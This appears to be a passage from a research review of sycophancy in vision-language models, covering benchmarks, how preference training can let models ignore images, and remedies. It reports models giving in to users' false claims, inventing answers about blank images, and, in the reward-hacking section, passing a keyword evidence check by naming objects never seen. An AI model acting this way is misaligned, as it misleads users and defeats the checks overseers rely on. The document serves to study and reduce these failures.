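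The same paper introduced WhatIfVis, a set of 3,049 pictures that contradict common knowledge, such as the Eiffel Tower surrounded by desert, each paired with a sentence stating what it shows. The researchers gave six models either the picture or the sentence, and told them either to consider only that evidence or to ignore it and answer from general knowledge. When told to consider only the evidence, the models followed it 73.9% of the time if it was a sentence and 45.7% if it was a picture. When told to ignore it, they succeeded about 69% of the time with either kind. The difficulty is therefore specific to following visual evidence, though part of it may again be that a sentence states the answer outright.

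The strongest evidence that models can use more of what they encode comes from an intervention in *Seeing or Knowing?*, which identified a single direction in the models' vectors that controls whether they follow the picture or their general knowledge. The researchers learned this direction from fine-tuned copies and then applied it to the original models. Under ordinary instructions, the original models gave both the right picture-based answer and the right knowledge-based answer for only 14.7% of pictures. Setting the direction to one value or the other raised this to 37.7% without any instruction, while a random direction reduced it to 5.9%. Fine-tuning raised it to 52.7% but helped least with questions about counts and weights, even though the reconstructions had given the clearest evidence of survival for counts.

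*Seeing or Knowing?* and *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025) also used activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another. *Seeing or Knowing?* found that the choice between the picture and prior knowledge happens in a narrow band of middle to upper layers, at a depth that varies between model designs. *Pathological Truth Bias* found that failures to combine text and images also occur in middle to late layers. These results are compatible with MM-SY's finding about upper layers, but in WhatIfVis the picture conflicts with a language prior, and a user's claim may work through different components.

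### Answering questions about a blank image

Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, tested what models do without visual evidence. They asked nine open models 1,000 questions each, first with the original image and again with a black one. They then used three tests to sort every pair of model and question.

1. *Does the model register that the image is missing?* The researchers measured how much more probable the model found statements such as "The image is completely black" after the change. The probability had to rise by a factor of about 4.5 per token for at least one statement.
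2. *Does the missing image affect the answer?* They used KL divergence to measure how far the probabilities of the model's next words moved.
3. *What does the model reply?* It can refuse or point out that the image is black, or it can answer as if it had seen something.

In 5.6% of pairs the model did not register the change, and in another 18.6% it registered the change but its probabilities moved little. In 28.1% the model registered the change and its probabilities shifted, but it still made up an answer. In the remaining 47.8% it refused or reported the problem. The two Qwen3-VL models refused or reported the problem in 93% and 98% of pairs, while Pixtral-12B made up an answer in 72%.

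Earlier versions of the paper put the share of invented answers at 75.9%, but Hong and Quan have withdrawn that figure. The old third test counted a reply as invented if the model assigned it a higher probability than a fixed refusal sentence. But a model's own reply is nearly always more probable than a sentence somebody else wrote, even when that reply is a refusal, so the test mislabelled 4,299 refusals as invented answers. The corrected figure ranges from 14.7% to 35.8% across the thresholds the researchers tried in the second test.

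Hong and Quan call the invented answers "visual sycophancy", but they are not sycophancy in the sense used here. No user made a false claim or pressured the model, and some of the questions could be answered from general knowledge. The experiment does show that a model can register a problem without mentioning it. In a small human study, 20 of 25 such replies gave no sign that the image was blank.

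Their probes also support only a narrow conclusion. At the best layer in each model, a probe told a black image from a real one at least 99% of the time. This shows that the models encode whether an image is missing, which is much easier than encoding how many people are on a crossing. Hong and Quan also cite a study by Zhang in which, for many wrong answers, probes could recover the right one from the middle layers, but patching those layers had no effect on the output. Information that a probe can read may therefore play no part in the model's answer.

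How often models invent answers also varies with their size and generation. The rate rose from 25.5% in the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL to 40.1% in the 72-billion version, and from 34.3% in the 11-billion version of Llama 3.2 to 48.0% in the 90-billion version. In the newer Qwen3-VL models, it was 3.9% and 0.9%. Hong and Quan suspect that better post-training explains the improvement, but they cannot separate its effect from those of other changes between generations. Researchers could connect the test to sycophancy by adding a user who claims to see something in the black image.

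### Written reasoning under pressure

Models that reason in writing often describe the image before they answer. Islam and colleagues used these descriptions to test whether a user's false claim changes the description or only the final answer. Two language models judged the reasoning and the answer separately, and a third settled disagreements. They counted reasoning as sycophantic if the model treated the user's claim as a reason to revise without checking the claim against the image. On a sample of 200 responses, the judges agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

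The reasoning and the answer nearly always changed together. Across models, the sycophancy rates for reasoning and answers differed by an average of 1.4 percentage points when the user's claim came with the question and 0.8 points when it came after the first reply. In the first case, for example, Mistral Small 4 had rates of 61.4% for its reasoning and 59.6% for its answers. Models under pressure therefore rarely describe the image correctly and then give a wrong answer. Some of this agreement is expected, however, because reasoning normally ends by stating the answer.

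Where the reasoning first went wrong depended on the task. With clocks, the first error was usually in the description of the image. For example, a model might misreport the position of the hands. With pictures designed to invite stereotypes, the first error was more often a sentence accepting the user's view, and with pathology slides it was a mixture of the two. These findings are tentative because annotators agreed less about where the reasoning went wrong than about whether it did.

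The models were most sycophantic about pathology slides. When the user's claim came after the first reply instead of with the question, the rate of sycophantic reasoning on these slides rose from 76% to 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 60% to 87% for GPT-5.4 Mini and from 26% to 58% for Gemini 3 Flash. The models' uncertainty may be part of the reason, since the questions had yes-or-no answers and about half of a model's guesses would have counted as correct first answers.

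A model could settle on the user's answer first and then write a description to match, so a change in the written description does not prove that the model's reading of the image changed. Islam and colleagues' experiment with restored reasoning tests whether the reasoning affects the answer. They ran it on three of the five models, using questions on which a model had given in to all five kinds of pressure, and left the image and the user's claim in place.

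Restoring the reasoning corrected only 31.4% of the sycophantic answers on pathology slides, compared with 79.2% on mathematics problems. In mathematics, the answer evidently depends on the reasoning before it, although the restored reasoning also gave the model a worked solution to copy. On the slides, the models usually kept the wrong answer even when given their own correct description of the image. These were the cases in which they had deferred to the user most consistently, so the correction rate for ordinary cases may be higher. Still, a false description cannot be the only cause of those errors, because the models repeated them after the researchers had removed it.

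## What preference training does when the data include images

Preference training could lead a model to disregard an image in two ways. It could reward agreement with users, as it sometimes does when the data are only text. It could also reward answers that look better even to someone who has not seen the image. This would teach the model to rely on text even when the user has made no false claim.

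### How the loss can fall without the image

When preference data include images, each example has an image m, a question q, a preferred response A and a rejected response B. For any response y, let

g(y) = ln( π(y | m, q) / π₀(y | m, q) ),

where π is the model in training and π₀ is the base policy. The DPO loss for the example is

loss = −ln σ( β × (g(A) − g(B)) ).

Here β is the penalty weight, and the quantity inside σ is the margin. The margin starts at zero, where the loss is ln 2 (about 0.69), and the loss falls as the margin grows.

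Both probabilities depend on the image, so the model might seem to need it. But suppose that training adds only a score s(q, y), which depends on the question and the response:

π(y | m, q) = π₀(y | m, q) × e^(s(q, y)/β) / Z(m, q).

The normalising factor Z is the same for A and B, so it cancels, and the margin becomes s(q, A) − s(q, B), which does not depend on the image. If preferred responses tend to share a textual feature, such as greater length or fewer incidental details, the model can lower the loss by favouring that feature. If the text alone identified the preferred response in 85% of pairs, a model that favoured the response predicted by the text, by the same margin in every pair, could reduce the average loss from 0.69 to 0.42.

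This shortcut also slows learning from the image. The update from each pair is proportional to σ(−margin), which falls from 0.5 at the start to about 0.05 when the margin reaches 3. Once the model has learned to rank a pair from the text alone, it therefore learns little about the image from that pair.

The trained model's answers still depend on the image through π₀, but the text score can outweigh the visual evidence. Suppose the base policy, shown a green banana, answers "green" 80% of the time and "yellow" 20%. If training multiplies the odds of "yellow" by six because that answer usually won, the model answers "yellow" 60% of the time. With β at 0.1, this requires a margin of only 0.18, which lowers the loss on a pair from 0.69 to 0.61.

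### Preferences between images

In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found evidence of this problem by training Bunny, a model with 3 billion parameters, with DPO on 10,000 preference pairs, once with the images and once without. They tested both versions on MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions designed to reveal invented content. The version trained without images did about as well as the other, or slightly better.

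DPO therefore gained nothing measurable from the images in these data. The result is weaker evidence that DPO taught the model to ignore images, because DPO with images raised Bunny's score only slightly, from 2.11 to 2.28 out of 6.

To make the model use the image, Wang and colleagues added a second kind of preference, which keeps the response fixed and varies the image. Training raises the probability of the preferred response more when the model sees the original image than when it sees a random crop of less than 20% of it. They also added an "anchor", which discourages the model from making the preferred response less probable than it was at the start. Ordinary DPO can lower that probability because it rewards only the difference between two responses. The table shows the results, including those for versions of mDPO without one of the additions. The last two columns give the share of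 responses with invented content on MMHal-Bench and on Object HalBench, a test of detailed image descriptions.

| Model | Training | MMHal-Bench score | Invented content, MMHal-Bench | Invented objects, Object HalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny 3B | None | 2.11 | 58% | 43.0% |
| | DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% |
| | mDPO without image preferences | 2.36 | 53% | 40.3% |
| | mDPO without the anchor | 2.50 | 48% | 34.3% |
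| | mDPO | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | None | 2.19 | 57% | 54.7% |
| | DPO | 2.14 | 65% | 49.0% |
| | mDPO | 2.39 | 54% | 35.7% |

The image preferences contributed more than the anchor. The choice of rejected image also mattered. When the rejected image was a random, unrelated one, which is easy to tell from the original, Bunny still invented objects in 40.7% of its descriptions. Some of mDPO's improvement may come from Bunny saying less, since on a third benchmark its descriptions covered 75.6% of the objects in the images before training and 67.4% after.

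MMHal-Bench also includes about a dozen questions with a false premise. Bunny scored 0.83 out of 6 on these before training, 1.50 after DPO and 4.17 after mDPO, so even ordinary DPO made it slightly better at resisting the user's mistakes. A dozen questions are too few for a firm conclusion, and none of them involves a user who objects to a correct answer.

Later work found a mathematical flaw in comparing images this way. In the theory behind DPO, the reward for a response is β × g(y) + β × ln Z(m, q). The Z term cancels when two responses to the same image are compared, but comparing the same response across two images m and m′ leaves a remainder of β × (ln Z(m, q) − ln Z(m′, q)), which the loss omits. *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026) describes this remainder as an uncontrollable offset that shifts the model's decision boundary by a different amount in each example.

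*Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025) avoids the flaw by generating a preferred response for each of two contrasting images. Response A should beat A′ for the first image, and A′ should beat A for the second. The Z terms cancel again, and the text shortcut stops working. A text-only score that favours A by t helps with one image and hurts with the other, so the average loss is

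½ ln(1 + e^(−t)) + ½ ln(1 + e^t),

which is never below ln 2. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026) uses a related idea for pathology, adding a second real slide with the opposite verified finding. Researchers can't faithfully edit slides that contain billions of pixels, and a slide that merely looks similar may have the same answer. Removing one shortcut does not solve every problem with the data, however. *DA-DPO* (2026) reports that multimodal DPO still tends to overfit when the preference data are imbalanced.

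### Reward models that barely need the picture

Methods with a separate reward model have the same problem. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained and tested reward models based on InternVL2-8B on three sets of preferences about images. They repeated this with the images removed from training, testing or both. The table shows how often the reward models chose the preferred response on new pairs from the same dataset.

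| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| No | No | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |
| Yes | No | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |

Reward models trained with images lost an average of only 2.8 percentage points of accuracy when the researchers removed the images. But what the models had learned from the text did not carry over well to other data. Their accuracy averaged 91.4% on the dataset used for training and 68.1% on the others. On those other datasets, they were 39.5 points less accurate on pairs that a text-only model got wrong than on pairs it got right.

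POVID shows how such a shortcut can arise. Its rejected responses are good answers with false details inserted, which often had little to do with the question. A reward model can learn to penalise irrelevant detail whether or not it is true. The model trained on POVID was right on every new POVID pair but on only 47.8% of pairs in one of the other datasets, which is worse than guessing. Length explains only a little of the problem, because the text-only models remained accurate when the researchers balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses.

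Li, Wen and colleagues then gave more training weight to pairs that a text-only model misjudged. This raised average accuracy on unfamiliar data from 68.1% to 78.5%, which suggests that text shortcuts had caused part of the failure.

None of these tests involved a user contradicting the image, but the results suggest that a reward model that judges mainly from text would be poor at penalising false concessions. If a user insists that an occupied pedestrian crossing is empty and the model apologises, only the photograph shows that the apology is wrong. Little would then counteract any preference for agreement that the reward model has learned from text.

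Reward models for image generators, which judge pictures instead of answers, show a similar trade-off. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) found that no existing model trained on human preferences was good at both predicting preferences and visual reasoning. The paper's method recovered nearly all of the base model's visual reasoning without losing accuracy on preferences, so better training data can largely prevent the trade-off.

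### A failed attempt to stop invented answers

Hong and Quan, who tested models on black images, also tried to use DPO to stop Qwen2.5-VL-7B from inventing answers about them. They built 3,087 pairs in which the preferred response was the model's answer to the real image and the rejected response was its answer to the black one. After training, the model invented answers for 99.7% of black images, up from 45.8%, and its accuracy on real images fell slightly, from 72.1% to 71.1%.

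They conclude that the model memorised the preferred kind of text without changing how it used the image. This could happen because the preferred responses answered the question, while many of the rejected ones said that the image was black. The text alone is enough to distinguish them, so a model can lower its DPO loss by always giving an answer.

Hong and Quan's choice of pairs probably made this worse. They meant to select questions where the model had invented an answer to the black image, but their rule also counted refusals as inventions, an error they later corrected. In their evaluation data, the old rule selected 72.4% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's responses, and refusals made up 46.9 percentage points of that total. If the training data had a similar mix, about two-thirds of the rejected responses were the honest replies the researchers wanted to encourage. They did not repeat the training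 with the corrected rule, so the experiment cannot show what well-chosen pairs would have done.

The trained model still distinguished a black image from a real one, much more strongly than before on the researchers' measure, but it answered anyway. In a second attempt, Hong and Quan trained the model to prefer successful step-by-step reasoning to its original wrong answers. Accuracy improved on complex questions but fell from 85.4% to 46.3% on yes-or-no questions about which objects were present, because the model said no too often. The Qwen3-VL models' refusals suggest that other kinds of post-training may work better.

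### When raters check answers against the image

Preference training can make models more faithful to images if the raters judge faithfulness. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, used this approach to train LLaVA-RLHF, which they describe as the first vision-language model trained with RLHF. Crowdworkers compared responses to 10,000 prompts and had to choose the one with less invented content, using helpfulness only to break ties. The raters who labeled data for InstructGPT, by contrast, had put helpfulness first.

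Even with these instructions, the first reward model sometimes failed to notice invented details. The researchers therefore gave it extra information about each image, such as five captions written by people. They also penalised wrong answers to questions with a known answer, and long responses, which tended to contain more invented details. The trained model, LLaVA-RLHF, scored 60% higher on MMHal-Bench than the other models they tested. In one example, they asked for the gender of the person riding a motorcycle, though nobody was riding it. The original LLaVA answered that the rider was a woman, while LLaVA-RLHF pointed out that the image showed only a parked motorcycle.

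In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to correct responses instead of ranking them. The annotators rewrote the false parts of about 1,400 responses, making an average of 2.65 corrections in each. Training used each corrected response as the preferred answer and its original as the rejected one, with extra weight on the corrected words. The base model, Muffin, invented objects in 50.5% of its detailed descriptions, and the trained model did so in 12.2%. On a broader test, human annotators found invented content in 74.7% of Muffin's responses and 55.5% of the trained model's.

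Preference training does not account for all of this improvement, because Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on questions about images with human-written answers, which significantly reduced invented content by itself. In their comparison, LLaVA-RLHF also appears to improve on LLaVA by less than its 60% gain suggests. Human annotators found invented content in 65.6% of its MMHal-Bench responses, against 70.8% for LLaVA.

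A model can also make up fewer details without making better use of the image. The annotators for RLHF-V checked every response against its image, yet a text-only reward model could identify the preferred response in 85.5% of the pairs. Perhaps it had learned which details models often make up. A chat model could learn the same thing and leave those details out, which would also fit Bunny's less complete descriptions after mDPO.

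Some evidence suggests that preference training improves vision itself. *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (2025) compared DPO on preference pairs with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone, and found that DPO produced better vision. The comparison suggests that rejected responses can teach a model something useful about images that preferred responses alone do not.

Many developers now use AI models to check the training pairs. *Beyond Seeing* (2026), which trains LLaVA-1.5-7B to hallucinate less, initially keeps a pair if either of two AI judges approves it. An error that one judge misses can therefore enter the data even if the other detects it.

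### Rewards that a program can check

Rewarding correct answers does not guarantee that a model learns to look at images either. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems, rewarding it for correct answers in the right format. Its accuracy on new problems, shown with their diagrams, rose from 17.5% to 41.3%. When every training image was replaced with a plain gray one, accuracy on the same test rose to 30.0%, which is about half the gain made with the real images. For the 7-billion-parameter version, training on gray images produced 78% of the gain.

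Longer training could even damage vision. In two 400-step runs on real images, with the vision encoder also trainable, accuracy on geometry rose to 43.6% and 45.3%, but success at finding named points in a plot and reading their coordinates fell from 45.5% in the original model to 40.7% and 41.3%. This is the clearest evidence that optimising a reward can weaken the use of images while the main test score improves. However, the reward did not come from human ratings, and no user made a false claim.

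The same kind of reward had a very different effect when the task required the image. Ye, Jiang and colleagues created plots of labelled points and asked questions such as the x-coordinate of the lowest point. They made two versions of each plot, often with different answers to the same question, so a model could not get the answer from the text alone. Training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 42.5% to 87.5% on plots with more points than those it had trained on. Training on gray images produced almost none of this improvement, and adding a caption that gave away the answer reduced the improvement by nearly two-thirds.

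A reward for citing visual evidence works only if something reliable checks the evidence. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-VL models to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images. One reward scored only the form of the response and favoured refusals. A larger model judged that the 2-billion-parameter model exploited this reward in 42.6% of its responses. Adding a comparison with reference answers lowered the rate to 25.5%, but adding a keyword check for visual evidence raised it to 27.7%, because a model could pass the check by mentioning objects it had not seen. On questions about charts, checking the evidence with a vision-language model reduced the problem.

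### Comparing a model before and after training

Researchers could test the proposed link directly by measuring how often a vision-language model gives in to a user who contradicts an image, before and after ordinary preference training. There appears to be no published study of this kind, though a few come close.

*Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested models before and after reinforcement learning on questions that contradict the image, such as asking for the colour of a ball when there is no ball. During training, an AI judge rewarded responses that matched a reference answer pointing out the error. The table shows how often models accepted the false premise, as judged by a separate GPT-4o model not used in training.

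| Model | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 83.6% | 52.3% | 29.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 67.0% | 42.8% | 31.3% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 48.0% | 32.0% | 20.5% |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 70.6% | 70.3% | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning can therefore greatly reduce acceptance of a user's mistaken premise when training rewards correction. But every question in the training and test data contained an error, so a model that objected to every question would also have done well. LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL 7B probably did not learn to do this, because their scores on general vision tests changed little. InstructBLIP's result is unreliable because the model began to produce long, repetitive text during training. The tests also never had users object to a correct answer.

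The MM-SY study, which first appeared as *Have the VLMs Lost Confidence?* (2024), tested such objections before and after DPO. DPO cut LLaVA's sycophancy rate from 94.6% to less than 25.4%, but it also cut the correction rate from 98.6% to 1.7%. The researchers designed the training pairs to reduce sycophancy, so the result shows that preference training can change visual sycophancy but does not show how ordinary preference data affect it. More recent tests, such as the one by Islam and colleagues, compare only finished models.

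The claim that preference training causes visual sycophancy therefore rests on evidence from text and on analogy. That evidence also suggests that different kinds of sycophancy may have different origins. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) followed five lines of text models through 13 checkpoints. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt. Giving up a stated answer when the user objected was largely absent from base models but present in every model after post-training. If vision-language models follow the same pattern, a false hint given with the question should sway them before any preference training, and post-training should mainly affect how they respond when the user objects to their first answer.

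A direct experiment could start with one vision-language model after supervised fine-tuning and train four copies of it:

- one on ordinary preference pairs with their images;
- one on the same pairs with gray images;
- one on the same pairs and images, but with the labels swapped wherever the preferred response accepts a false claim about the image;
- one by imitation of the preferred responses alone.

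The researchers would then have users make true and false objections to answers from each copy and from the original model. Some questions would be about images, and others about written descriptions of the same images.

If ordinary preference data reward agreement, the first copy should give in to the user more often than the original does, whether it is given images or descriptions, and swapping the labels should reverse the increase. If the training mainly weakens the use of images, the first two copies should give in more often with images but not with descriptions. They should also make more mistakes about images when the user makes no claim. If all four copies behave like the original, the sycophancy must come from earlier training.

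The experiment would also need to vary who supplies the preferences. When Blank and colleagues trained a text model only on the pairs that a GPT model had judged, its sycophancy rose less than half as much as it did with the full dataset. Results from AI preferences may therefore not apply to human preferences, so at least one set should come from people who can see the images.

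## Reducing deference while keeping models open to correction

A good remedy lowers the sycophancy rate while keeping the correction rate high. The sensitivity measure d′, which Basta and colleagues used for text, combines the two rates, so it helps show whether a model now judges users' claims better or just accepts fewer of them.

### Changing the data or the reward

The earliest remedies changed the training data. Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, fine-tuned text models on examples constructed to reduce sycophancy. Li and colleagues point out that early work of this kind measured only sycophancy, so it could not show whether the models had also stopped accepting valid corrections.

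In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward. According to Shapira and colleagues, best-of-N sampling with this reward produced less sycophantic answers.

In their analysis of RLHF, Shapira and colleagues work out how large such a penalty needs to be. They require that training does not make the model agree with a false claim more often than the base policy does. Among all policies that meet this condition, they choose the one closest in KL divergence to the result of ordinary RLHF. Developers can obtain it by subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every response that agrees with the false claim:

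corrected reward = r(y) − λ × a(y), where λ = max(0, ln(M₁ / M₀) / β).

As before, a(y) is 1 for agreement and 0 for correction, and M₁ and M₀ are the averages of e^(βr) over agreeing and correcting responses. Without a penalty, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by M₁/M₀. The penalty also multiplies them by e^(−βλ), and this value of λ makes the two factors cancel. If M₁ is smaller than M₀, training already reduces agreement and the penalty is zero. The penalty doesn't change the relative probabilities of two agreeing responses or of two corrections, so the model keeps whatever else it learned from the reward about good answers.

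If rewards don't vary within each group, the earlier reward gap of 0.41 requires a penalty of 0.41 at any β. When rewards do vary, the necessary penalty depends on β. In the earlier example with rare excellent corrections, it is 0.83 at β = 1, 0.19 at β = 2 and zero at β = 3, where those corrections are enough on their own.

This penalty prevents an increase in sycophancy but does not remove existing sycophancy. In Blank and colleagues' tests of OLMo 3, preventing the increase during DPO would still have left a sycophancy rate of 12%. A larger penalty could reduce the rate further but would also move the model further from the ordinary RLHF result.

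Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would take too much computation and might not generalise to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false claim. This penalty keeps the average rate of agreement from rising, but the model may still become more sycophantic on some prompts if it becomes less so on others.

The hardest practical problem is detecting when a model agrees with a false claim. Users often imply their beliefs without stating them, and a neutral reply can look like a mild endorsement. The detector could be another language model, a small classifier or a probe on the model's activations. A model trained against an imperfect detector may also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

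The detector must also distinguish false claims from true ones. If it penalises all agreement by 0.41 and β is 5, the penalty divides the odds of accepting a true claim by about 7.6, so a model that would otherwise accept 80% of true claims accepts only 35%. For questions about pictures, the detector would have to check the claim against the image, which will be difficult if it relies on text as heavily as some reward models do.

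Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty in training. They think their analysis supports replacing human ratings with explicit rules or supervision by AI models. But Bharadwaj and colleagues found that AI judges preferred sycophantic answers more than people did, so replacing the raters would not necessarily help.

### Training models to resist false claims about images

In the MM-SY study, Li and colleagues tried three remedies on vision-language models. The first was an instruction that described the model as confident and brave enough to defend the right answer. The second was supervised fine-tuning on LLaVA's usual training data plus 1,000 synthetic conversations. The third was DPO on 10,000 synthetic examples. Both training sets included users who were right and users who were wrong, and the loss weighted the two equally.

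The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5 7B and InternVL-1.5 26B. The last column is d′, calculated from the sycophancy and correction rates.

| Model | Remedy | Accuracy before the user objects | Sycophancy rate | Correction rate | Correction rate, answer not supplied | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | None | 84.7% | 94.6% | 98.6% | 3.0% | 0.6 |
| | Instruction | 84.7% | 86.8% | 88.2% | 8.7% | 0.1 |
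| | Fine-tuning | 88.1% | 25.4% | 42.1% | 24.6% | 0.5 |
| | DPO | 84.3% | 5.4% | 1.7% | 0.1% | −0.5 |
| InternVL-1.5 | None | 93.2% | 90.6% | 98.6% | 33.0% | 0.9 |
| | Instruction | 93.1% | 77.7% | 94.7% | 25.5% | 0.9 |
| | Fine-tuning | 92.1% | 18.2% | 19.2% | 16.0% | 0.0 |
| | DPO | 93.7% | 13.2% | 29.7% | 35.2% | 0.6 |

None of the remedies raised d′ in either model, even where the sycophancy rate fell sharply. They mainly made the models less willing to change their answers, although the training data included corrections the models should have accepted.

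The estimates of d′ are rough. The two rates come from different questions, because a model can abandon a correct answer only on questions it first answered correctly. InternVL initially answered only about 100 of the 1,500 questions incorrectly, so its correction rates are based on a small sample.

Li and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion from the cases where the user's hint did not give the right answer. In these cases, fine-tuning raised LLaVA's correction rate from 3.0% to 24.6%, and DPO raised InternVL's from 33.0% to 35.2%. They suggest fine-tuning for models that rarely correct themselves and DPO for models that already do so moderately well. However, each question had four options, so a model that always switched to one of the other three at random would be right 33% of the time. InternVL's rates are not clear evidence that it looked at the image again.

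### Sycophantic Reflective Tuning

Pi and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they fine-tuned models to resist misleading claims about images. They suggest that the models had learned a shortcut, which was to keep their first answer whatever the user said. Their alternative, Sycophantic Reflective Tuning (SRT), trains a model to write out three steps before it replies:

1. *Describe the image.* The model puts the visual evidence into words, which it usually handles better than images.
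2. *Weigh the user's claim.* It compares the claim with the description and the image, and decides whether the user is misleading it or correcting it.
3. *Conclude.* It uses the first two steps to decide on its answer.

The training set has about 30,000 examples from eight datasets of questions about images. GPT-4o-mini wrote the misleading and corrective claims in these examples, as well as the three steps of each response. The model's first answer is wrong in some two-round examples, so the researchers excluded first answers from the loss to avoid teaching the model to repeat those mistakes.

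They tested the models on yes-or-no questions. The table compares SRT with ordinary fine-tuning and, for Qwen2-VL, with two variants. In one, they asked the original model to follow the three steps without any training. In the other, they trained the model to describe the image and conclude, but left out the second step.

| Model | Version | Sycophancy rate | Correction rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
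| Qwen2-VL 7B | Original | 13.0% | 34.4% | 0.7 |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.6% | 6.2% | 1.0 |
| | SRT | 3.5% | 28.9% | 1.3 |
| | Three steps by instruction only | 35.1% | 60.0% | 0.6 |
| | SRT without weighing the claim | 1.6% | 10.2% | 0.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Original | 19.3% | 41.7% | 0.7 |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.6% | 2.2% | 0.5 |
| | SRT | 6.6% | 25.2% | 0.8 |

SRT reduced Qwen2-VL's sycophancy by nearly three-quarters and its rate of accepting corrections by only a sixth. The model became better at distinguishing right users from wrong ones, which none of the remedies in MM-SY achieved. LLaVA improved less, and its rate of accepting corrections fell by about 40%.

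Weighing the user's claim seems to be the essential step. Without it, Qwen2-VL's correction rate fell to 10.2%, even though the model still described the image. Training was also necessary, since instructing the original model to follow the same steps made it much more sycophantic.

SRT also reduced accuracy less than ordinary fine-tuning did when the user offered no opinion. Qwen2-VL's score on these questions fell from 1,847 out of 2,200 to 1,827 with SRT and to 1,754 with ordinary fine-tuning. The main drawback is that the written steps slow the model down. Answering 1,200 questions took 7 minutes 39 seconds with them and 2 minutes 9 seconds without them.

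The users in these tests expressed their opinions tentatively, so SRT may work less well against the insistent users in MM-SY. The model also describes the image after reading the user's claim. Having it describe the image first, as Lai and Huang did with GPT-5.1, might improve SRT, but Pi and colleagues did not try this.

### Rewording the user's message

Developers can also reduce sycophancy without retraining the model, for example by making the user's message less leading before the model answers. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, found that models were much more sycophantic when users made statements than when they asked questions. Sycophancy rose steadily with the user's stated certainty, and was higher when the user wrote in the first person. Turning statements into questions before the model answered reduced sycophancy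 more reliably than telling the model not to be sycophantic.

Science in Parliament's *Why Asking Better Questions Can Improve AI Chatbot Answers* describes tests that covered 440 prompt variations and included GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It reports a 24% reduction in "agreement bias", but it is unclear whether this is a relative reduction or one in percentage points.

*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found evidence that the wording of an opinion affects how readily models follow it. It tested 14 models on 42,000 factual questions, with correct and incorrect opinions phrased in 21 ways. All the models were susceptible to the opinions. Presenting an opinion as one the model shared, as in "we think", had the strongest effect, and attributing it to another AI had the weakest. A model's general readiness to follow opinions was distinct from its sensitivity to their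 wording, so a rewording that helps one model may do little for another that is equally sycophantic.

For images, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy in Vision-Language Models*, combined rewording with a change to how the model chooses its words. A language model first removes the suggestion from the user's question. "Is there a dog in the image? It seems like there isn't" becomes "Is there a dog in the image?" The vision-language model then processes both versions with the same image, and the method combines their logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities:

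combined logits = (1 + α) × logits for the neutral question − α × logits for the leading question.

If α is zero, the model answers the neutral question. A positive α also pushes the answer away from what the user suggested. The method increases α when the two versions of the question produce very different probabilities, and it excludes words that are implausible in context. A final step is meant to reduce the influence of emotional questions, but the published formula multiplies every word's probability by the same factor and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one, so the step has no effect.

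The table shows accuracy on yes-or-no questions about objects (the hardest part of the POPE benchmark) and on questions about everyday scenes (RealworldQA). Every suggestion in the leading questions was false.

| Model | POPE, neutral | POPE, leading | POPE, leading with remedy | RealworldQA, neutral | RealworldQA, leading | RealworldQA, leading with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 82.2% | 49.0% | 85.6% | 52.1% | 10.7% | 51.8% |
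| CogVLM2 | 86.8% | 57.0% | 87.6% | 63.7% | 9.2% | 47.7% |
| InternVL-1.5 | 78.8% | 59.0% | 78.6% | 59.1% | 40.8% | 50.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 84.6% | 70.9% | 84.8% | 56.9% | 42.2% | 54.5% |
| mPLUG-Owl2.1 | 80.0% | 51.5% | 79.9% | 55.7% | 32.2% | 42.8% |

The remedy restored nearly all the lost accuracy on POPE and much of it on RealworldQA. But a test in which the user is always wrong favours any method that makes a model disagree with the user, especially on yes-or-no questions, where rejecting the user's answer leaves only the right one. This may explain why some models given the remedy did better than they had on neutral questions.

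Judging by the formula, the method would probably handle true suggestions badly. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question 40% of the time, and a true suggestion raises this to 80%. With α = 0.5, the combined logits give the right answer a probability of 21%, so the true suggestion makes the model less accurate than no suggestion. Zhao and colleagues' tests with false suggestions could not detect this problem.

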